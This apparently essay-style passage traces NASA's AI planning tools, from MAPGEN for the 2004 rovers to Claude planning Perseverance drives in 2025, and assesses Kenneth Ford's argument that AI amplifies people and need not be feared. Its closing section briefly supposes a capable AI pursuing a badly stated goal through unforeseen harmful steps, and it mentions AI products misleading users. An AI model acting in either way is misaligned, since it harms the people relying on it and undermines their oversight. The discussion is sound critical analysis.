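After the rovers Spirit and Opportunity reached Mars in 2004, a team on Earth planned their activities together with MAPGEN (Mixed Initiative Activity Planning Generator), a program supplied by Ames. Each day, the team had to study new data, choose the next day's science and prepare the commands in time to transmit them.

*Intelligence Report*, a magazine from the NASA Ames Research Center division that developed MAPGEN, describes how the program worked. MAPGEN generated a plan that took account of hundreds of flight rules and resource limits. The user guided the process, tried alternatives and could override the program. This was especially useful when late rover data showed that a finished plan was unsafe or impossible. Planners working by hand would have had to cancel the next day's science, but with MAPGEN they could revise the plan in time.

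The magazine reported that MAPGEN allowed up to 50 percent more science on the hardest days. The figure came from Larry Soderblom of the U.S. Geological Survey, a science team member and experienced user, who estimated that without MAPGEN the mission might have lost 30 percent, "maybe even 50 percent", in complicated cases. Nobody seems to have measured the effect. JPL's decision to pay for MAPGEN during the extended mission is better evidence that it helped.

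Even with MAPGEN, about 240 people worked around the clock on the rover mission, and the same magazine called the process of preparing commands "excessively manual".

### How the program ended

By September 2004, the Intelligent Systems program was no longer separate. President Bush had announced a new plan for human and robotic exploration that January, and NASA had shifted its research toward it. NASA Ames Research Center's *Statement of Work for Computational Sciences Research and Development Services* (2004), a draft contract document from that September, lists Intelligent Systems as one of three elements of a broader computing program under Exploration Systems. NASA seems to have absorbed the program without formally closing it. If the pilot year was 2000, this happened before the first five-year phase could have finished.

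Ames used some of its new exploration money to study who should monitor and control power, propulsion and life support on NASA's next crewed spacecraft. The options were the crew, the ground staff, and software on board or on the ground. Cooke had answered that question in general terms. The new study began by looking at how people ran the shuttle and the space station, which was closer to Clancey's approach.

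### A language model plans a drive

Two decades later, JPL tried a very different kind of planning software, Anthropic's AI model Claude. The Perseverance rover drove 210 meters on Mars on December 8, 2025, and 246 meters on December 10, along routes Claude had planned. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), human planners normally study the terrain and mark waypoints, where the rover takes up new instructions. Claude did this using images from orbit and data on the slope of the ground. Engineers then tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars.

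According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL engineers first gave Claude data and knowledge from years of driving rovers, then reviewed its plans and made minor changes. JPL's announcement therefore seems to overstate Claude's independence when it describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners". The drivers divided one part of the route more precisely because they also had pictures the rover had taken from the ground. Claude had worked without these pictures, which showed more clearly where sand ripples bordered a narrow passage. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also reports the engineers' early estimate that using it would halve route-planning time.

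Both MAPGEN and Claude ran on Earth, and people had the final say over both. MAPGEN contained the flight rules and checked people's work against them. Jeff Norris, who used it at JPL, said it was "a relief to know that it was watching" for violations. But the engineers and their simulator checked Claude's work.

The drives also do not fit neatly into Cooke's division of labor. Judging terrain from images, which people had done for every Mars rover over 28 years, is not scientific discovery, but it takes more skill than the routine reasoning he wanted to delegate.

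AI-planned routes had apparently not become standard by October 2026, when Perseverance set a new distance record for driving on another world. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) still described planners on Earth selecting the waypoints. The rover's AutoNav software plots the course between them, and Perseverance has used it for more than 90 percent of the distance it has driven.

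The rover also manages more of its own schedule. The onboard planner that JPL was preparing in 2022 went into use on October 5, 2023. It adjusts the schedule to current conditions and to how long activities actually take, as Chien, Francis and Gaines explain in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (2026). The planner has cut idle time significantly, and Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that scientific productivity rose by more than 10 percent.

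People who work with such planners still need to understand the planners' choices. Dorais and colleagues had warned that autonomous systems would frustrate astronauts who couldn't explain or predict the systems' behavior. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) addresses this problem for a solar-powered lunar rover that has to stay in sunlight and radio contact as much as possible. The planning software chooses the route, and a language model explains the choice to users who may not know how the planner works.

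## Ford's argument that intelligent machines extend people

NASA's engineers defended onboard autonomy mainly by pointing to radio delay and the cost of ground crews. Ford had a more general view of what intelligent machines are for, and he had published much of it before he came to Ames. He thought AI researchers were wrong to make imitating people their goal. People have always made devices to get around the limits of their minds, and he saw AI as a new way of making them. Such a device works only together with its user, so researchers should judge the two as one system, which performs well when the device fits the person. Ford concluded that AI should amplify human thought, and he liked to read "AI" as "amplified intelligence".

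### Birds, airplanes and the Turing test

In 1995, Ford and Patrick Hayes, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who later joined Ford's institute, argued against imitation as a goal for artificial intelligence. Their paper, *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, rejected the goal that Alan Turing had suggested for the field in 1950. Turing described a game in which a judge converses with an unseen man and woman and tries to tell which is the woman. He then proposed that a machine take the man's place. Most people know a simpler version, in which the judge has to tell a person from a machine.

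Hayes and Ford thought both versions were badly designed experiments. The machine wins if the judge finds no difference, but a judge can also miss a difference through lack of skill. The game can't measure partial progress, because a player who slips in a tenth of the conversation will nearly always lose. It also rewards trickery. In one competition based on the test, the winning program mistyped words on purpose and then corrected them at human speed. Some judges there took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs.

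Hayes and Ford also saw little use for a machine that passed the Turing test, since the world has plenty of people and programs are often valuable because they do what people can't. Critics called expert systems "brittle" because they worked only in the domain they were built for, but people don't criticize most machines for that. Hayes and Ford said they looked forward to owning several "useful idiot savants" to mow the lawn and prepare their taxes.

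The argument's main comparison was with flight. When nobody knew how birds flew, it made sense to copy their feathers, beaks and flapping, and a 1911 textbook on airplane design still included flapping wings. The Wright brothers got further by dividing the problem into lift, stability, control and power-to-weight ratio, and solving these one at a time. Experiments with artificial flyers then led to the idea of the airfoil, which people could later recognize in a gull's wing. An airplane can fly at three times the speed of sound, and engineers don't consider its inability to land on a branch a failure.

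Chatbots are a difficult case for this argument. They learn largely by predicting text that people wrote, which is a form of imitation, and they have become some of the most widely used AI tools. Hayes and Ford had suggested that human conversation might always be beyond computers, and had called a truly human-like program "nearly useless". But they were objecting to imitation as the measure of success, and were open to different methods. In a dispute over machine translation, they saw no reason to exclude statistical techniques applied to large collections of text. They could fairly reply that people use chatbots to get work done and seldom care whether the program could pass for a person.

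Hayes and Ford contrasted artificial superhumans that might replace people with clever artifacts that people could use. A bigger gap in the argument is that giving up imitation does not necessarily lead to amplifying people, since a machine can be quite unlike a person and still do a person's job alone, as their lawn mower would. Ford gave a starker example in *The AI Problem*, a 2004 interview in Astrobiology Magazine, where he described smart weapons as flying machines that already pursued goals by themselves. The history of flight supports his advice on how to build a machine, but it leaves open whether the machine needs a human operator.

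### Is AI like an abacus?

Ford, Hayes and colleagues (2015) argue in *Cognitive Orthoses* that AI belongs to a historical series of tools that make up for limits people have always recognized in themselves. Writing stores information so that nobody has to remember it, and the abacus helps with arithmetic. They also mention Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who imagined a machine that would assist memory.

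Ford's name for these devices changed over the years. At NASA he called them cognitive prostheses and compared them to eyeglasses. In Science News (2003) he preferred to compare them to binoculars, because eyeglasses correct a weakness and he wanted to build on the strengths of human thought. By 2015 he and his co-authors called most of them orthoses. An orthosis corrects or amplifies an ability a person already has, while a prosthesis replaces one that is missing.

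The strength of this argument depends on whether AI resembles the earlier tools in the series. Kowalski, in *Power Tools*, thinks it does not. He points out that a carpenter who moves from a handsaw to a circular saw has no crisis of faith, because the saw's power feels like the carpenter's own, and that writing and the abacus also seemed passive at first. The difference is real, since a person using an abacus chooses the sum and decides when the answer is good enough, while Remote Agent did something close to both itself when it made a new plan.

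Others doubt that even the old tools amplify thought. McCarty (2019), in *cognitive prosthetics, expert systems*, quotes the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied how crews navigate large ships. Hutchins drew on work by Cole and Griffin to argue that tools seem to amplify thought only when observers focus on what the work produces. Someone with an abacus gets better answers, but by moving beads, which is a different skill from mental arithmetic. Ford could accept this, because he cared about how person and tool performed together. But it means the combined result can improve while the person does less and less of the thinking.

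The person may also end up weaker when the tool is gone. The 2019 essay *Cognitive Artifacts* separates tools that people can absorb into their thinking, such as maps and Arabic numerals, from technologies that don't leave them stronger. Some of the work at Ford's institute was of the first kind. Its concept-map software had students write out the ideas in a subject and link them with short phrases. Alberto Cañas, the institute's associate director, said that making a good map taught students far more than memorizing. Ford's own computer was apparently of the second kind, since he told Astrobiology Magazine that he "would be lost" without it.

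### What fit can do

Ford complained that that same computer didn't fit him well. It held almost no information about people, while he had to learn a good deal about it and adapt his hands to its keyboard. Ford and colleagues distinguished fitting the species, which suits nearly everyone, from fitting the individual, which must allow for differences between people. They claimed that fit determines how well the system performs "more than any other specific characteristic".

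The best test of this idea in Ford's circle was OZ, a cockpit display that David Still, a former Navy optometrist, developed at the institute. A conventional cockpit spreads essential information over six or more gauges, so the pilot has to look from one to another and combine the readings. OZ combined this information in one picture. Rows of bright dots showed the aircraft's pitch, roll, altitude and drift, and a simple outline of wings and nose showed the available flight paths and the engine power each would need. Still designed the picture to use peripheral vision, so a pilot could read it without moving the eyes, even if bright light had dulled the center of the visual field.

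In a study reported by Science News, 27 military flight instructors trained on the OZ display for several hours and then flew desktop simulations. They held altitude, heading and airspeed better with OZ than with the usual gauges, and said it was easier to use. The result is more impressive because they had years of practice on gauges. However, the study came from the display's developer, and OZ had not yet flown in an aircraft.

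The OZ study is good evidence that a machine's fit with its user matters when a person has to do the job. It doesn't show that fit matters more than anything else, because it compared two displays without varying the underlying capability. A planner that can't find a plan in time doesn't help its users, however well it suits them. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol without having to fit a human partner. Ford's claim applies only to tasks in which the person still contributes something, and the number of such tasks can change.

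Sometimes it is also easier to change people's routines than their technology. William Clancey used a program called Brahms to simulate the daily routine of a crew that spent 12 days in 2002 at a research station in the Utah desert, rehearsing for Mars. The simulations indicated that eating lunch and dinner earlier and having no afternoon meetings would free a good deal of time for science. Ford's broader principle of improving the whole system covers this case better than his slogan that technology should fit people, because the proposed changes were to the crew's schedule.

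Ford thought a well-fitted device becomes invisible to its user, as eyeglasses do. This seems right for glasses or a display, but less clearly so for software that makes decisions, because users who have stopped noticing it are less likely to catch its mistakes.

### A probe that decides alone

Ford used spacecraft far from Earth as an example of his view, although they are the hardest case for it. In the abstract of his 1998 Stanford talk, he wrote that space exploration combined two human traits, exploring and making things, and that NASA's computer scientists worked at the intersection of the two. A year later in Orlando, he applied the idea to robots. He said they were "carrying our intelligence and our curiosity", as Blank reported, and had to be "adaptable and self-reliant". He went on to describe cognitive prostheses in the same talk, evidently seeing no conflict between them and self-reliant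 robots.

Unlike eyeglasses, which do nothing until someone looks through them, a probe works when nobody is watching and takes over work that people used to do. Blank also quotes Pandu Nayak of the Remote Agent team saying that without onboard planning the ground team would have needed days to make a new plan. In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold discuss AI that extends human thought in terms of non-autonomous systems that people use as tools. A probe that makes its own plans would fall outside that description.

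According to the report from Orlando, Ford called robotic craft faster, better and cheaper than human exploration, which treats robots and people as alternatives. The sentence is Blank's paraphrase, so it may have simplified a more careful remark. Even taken literally, it needn't contradict the rest of the talk, because Ford's "our" covers different groups of people. A probe to the outer solar system replaces astronauts and some of the controllers, but it extends the reach of scientists, who receive data from somewhere they could never go.

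When Astrobiology Magazine asked Ford in 2004 about robots and human explorers, he replied that exploration would need both, and that the useful question was where the humans should be. They could stay on Earth, or work from Earth orbit, from orbit around the planet being explored, from its surface, or from a libration point, where the gravity of two bodies helps a craft hold its position. He favored some combination of these in sequence.

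Probes beyond Mars will travel without people for a long time yet, so the remaining question is which decisions people on Earth will keep. Ford suggested in the same interview that robots could explore by themselves and report back when they needed help or found something interesting, using criteria that people had given them. He said it made sense to let them do some of the planning because they were closer to the problems.

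Ford was happy for a computer to have physical control of a car, which he called self-driving, but *Amped Up* (Cardé, 2017) quotes him asking "who wants an autonomous car?" A truly autonomous car, he said, might decide that he had drunk enough and take him for a pizza when he had asked to go for a martini. By this definition, Remote Agent was self-driving rather than autonomous, because the team chose the goals and the software chose how to reach them.

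This is a reasonable way to count a lone probe as an extension of people, but it gets harder to apply when the probe has to choose which data to send home. Scientists can write down what they expect to find interesting, but they can't write a criterion for a discovery nobody has imagined. If the spacecraft discards the evidence for one, no one on Earth will know to ask for it. Ford's standard of fit is also hard to meet, because the scientists' control depends on how well they can express their goals to the software. Remote Agent did poorly by that standard because its goal file was notoriously difficult.

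### From what AI should do to what it will do

Ford's argument is about what researchers should build, but he often also made claims about what they were building or would build. In 1995 Hayes and Ford wrote that abandoning the Turing test would turn the field toward amplifying human abilities, and that this was already happening. Twenty years later Ford and colleagues wrote that amplification "is and should be" a principal goal of applied AI. They ended the article by predicting that computers would not become rivals or do people's thinking for them, and that they "will (and have already) become our amplifiers and teammates".

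Plenty of evidence supported the "have already". Hayes and Ford had listed cameras, copiers and cars that contained AI techniques but weren't advertised as intelligent. Supporting the "will" requires knowing what other researchers and their employers want, and Ford's statements on that conflict. In Silicon Republic's *Fears of AI run amok just like fears of first human flight* (August 2015), he said that AI researchers were not trying to imitate human abilities. Less than two years later, he told Cardé that some of them were trying to build machines that behaved indistinguishably from humans, and that his institute was a reaction to those researchers.

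The second account is closer to what Science News had found in 2003, when many researchers still hoped to build robots that would pass the Turing test. Rodney Brooks, who directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was working on sociable robots with expressive faces, and said he was "skeptical of people who are skeptical" of AI research. He was also helping to develop voice-controlled handheld computers, a human-centered project of the kind Ford preferred. The same laboratory could evidently pursue both goals, so progress on one did not guarantee that people would drop the other.

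In the same article Ford described his work more modestly, saying it would help people work out what they wanted from computers and "what roles we wish to retain for ourselves". This wording suggests that people have to choose amplification, and that it might not happen.

### Why Ford doubted that AI would be a catastrophe

Ford's confidence about AI risk depends on this prediction. The idea goes back to a footnote in which Hayes and Ford suggested that people feared superintelligent machines because they assumed such machines would have enormous political ambition and human moral weaknesses. Hayes and Ford granted that building a machine like that might be unwise, but saw no reason why anyone pursuing AI would have to.

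By 2015 the fear had become much more prominent, and Ford and colleagues said that critics had gone from calling AI impossible to calling it too dangerous within about a decade. They compared this to flight, which skeptics dismissed while the Wright brothers were already flying, and which campaigners in the 1920s wanted to ban by international agreement. They also concluded that the trouble with HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was that its makers had made it too human. Ford repeated both points to Silicon Republic in answer to warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. He still disagreed with Musk in two Florida lectures a few years later, according to a notice headed *Video of Ken Ford’s lecture on AI now available*.

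Ford's argument implies that intelligent machines are not rivals to fear, because they amplify human abilities and have no ambitions of their own. Its weak point is the assumption that only a machine with human motives could do serious harm. Remote Agent had no ambitions, yet mission managers still worried about the untested commands it might send. A far more capable system could do far more damage in the same way, by pursuing a badly stated goal through steps its users hadn't foreseen.

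Flight is a mixed precedent too. A ban would have been a great loss, and most of the fears about passenger travel did not come true, partly because governments licensed pilots, inspected aircraft and investigated crashes. But it was reasonable for people in the 1920s to think aircraft were dangerous to society, and within a generation bombers had destroyed whole cities.

Ford acknowledged some hazards. He told Cardé that people shouldn't feel threatened by machines, which are products of human ingenuity, but that any technology could be used for good or ill. Bombers, for example, are also products of human ingenuity. He worried that people had traded privacy for convenience and agreed to terms they never read, and that devices were replacing the company of other people. In a more recent podcast, Your Brain Explained's *Will AI Products Save Humanity or Destroy It?*, he discussed why AI products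 may mislead their users more often than the users realize. These are mostly problems of poor fit or careless use, the kind his theory would lead him to look for.

Ford's claim that computers would not do people's thinking for them has since become harder to defend. In December 2025, Claude planned two of Perseverance's drives. It judged the terrain and picked the waypoints, work that human planners normally do.

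Ford's best reply would be that Claude amplified, in his sense, the team as a whole. JPL's engineers supplied the data, corrected the routes and tested the commands, and a team that plans routes faster can explore more. But Claude did much of the thinking in choosing a route, and the reply weakens as such tasks get longer or if machines begin to choose the tasks themselves. Ford would then have to argue that people should keep certain roles even when a machine could fill them, and the comparison with eyeglasses doesn't help identify those roles.
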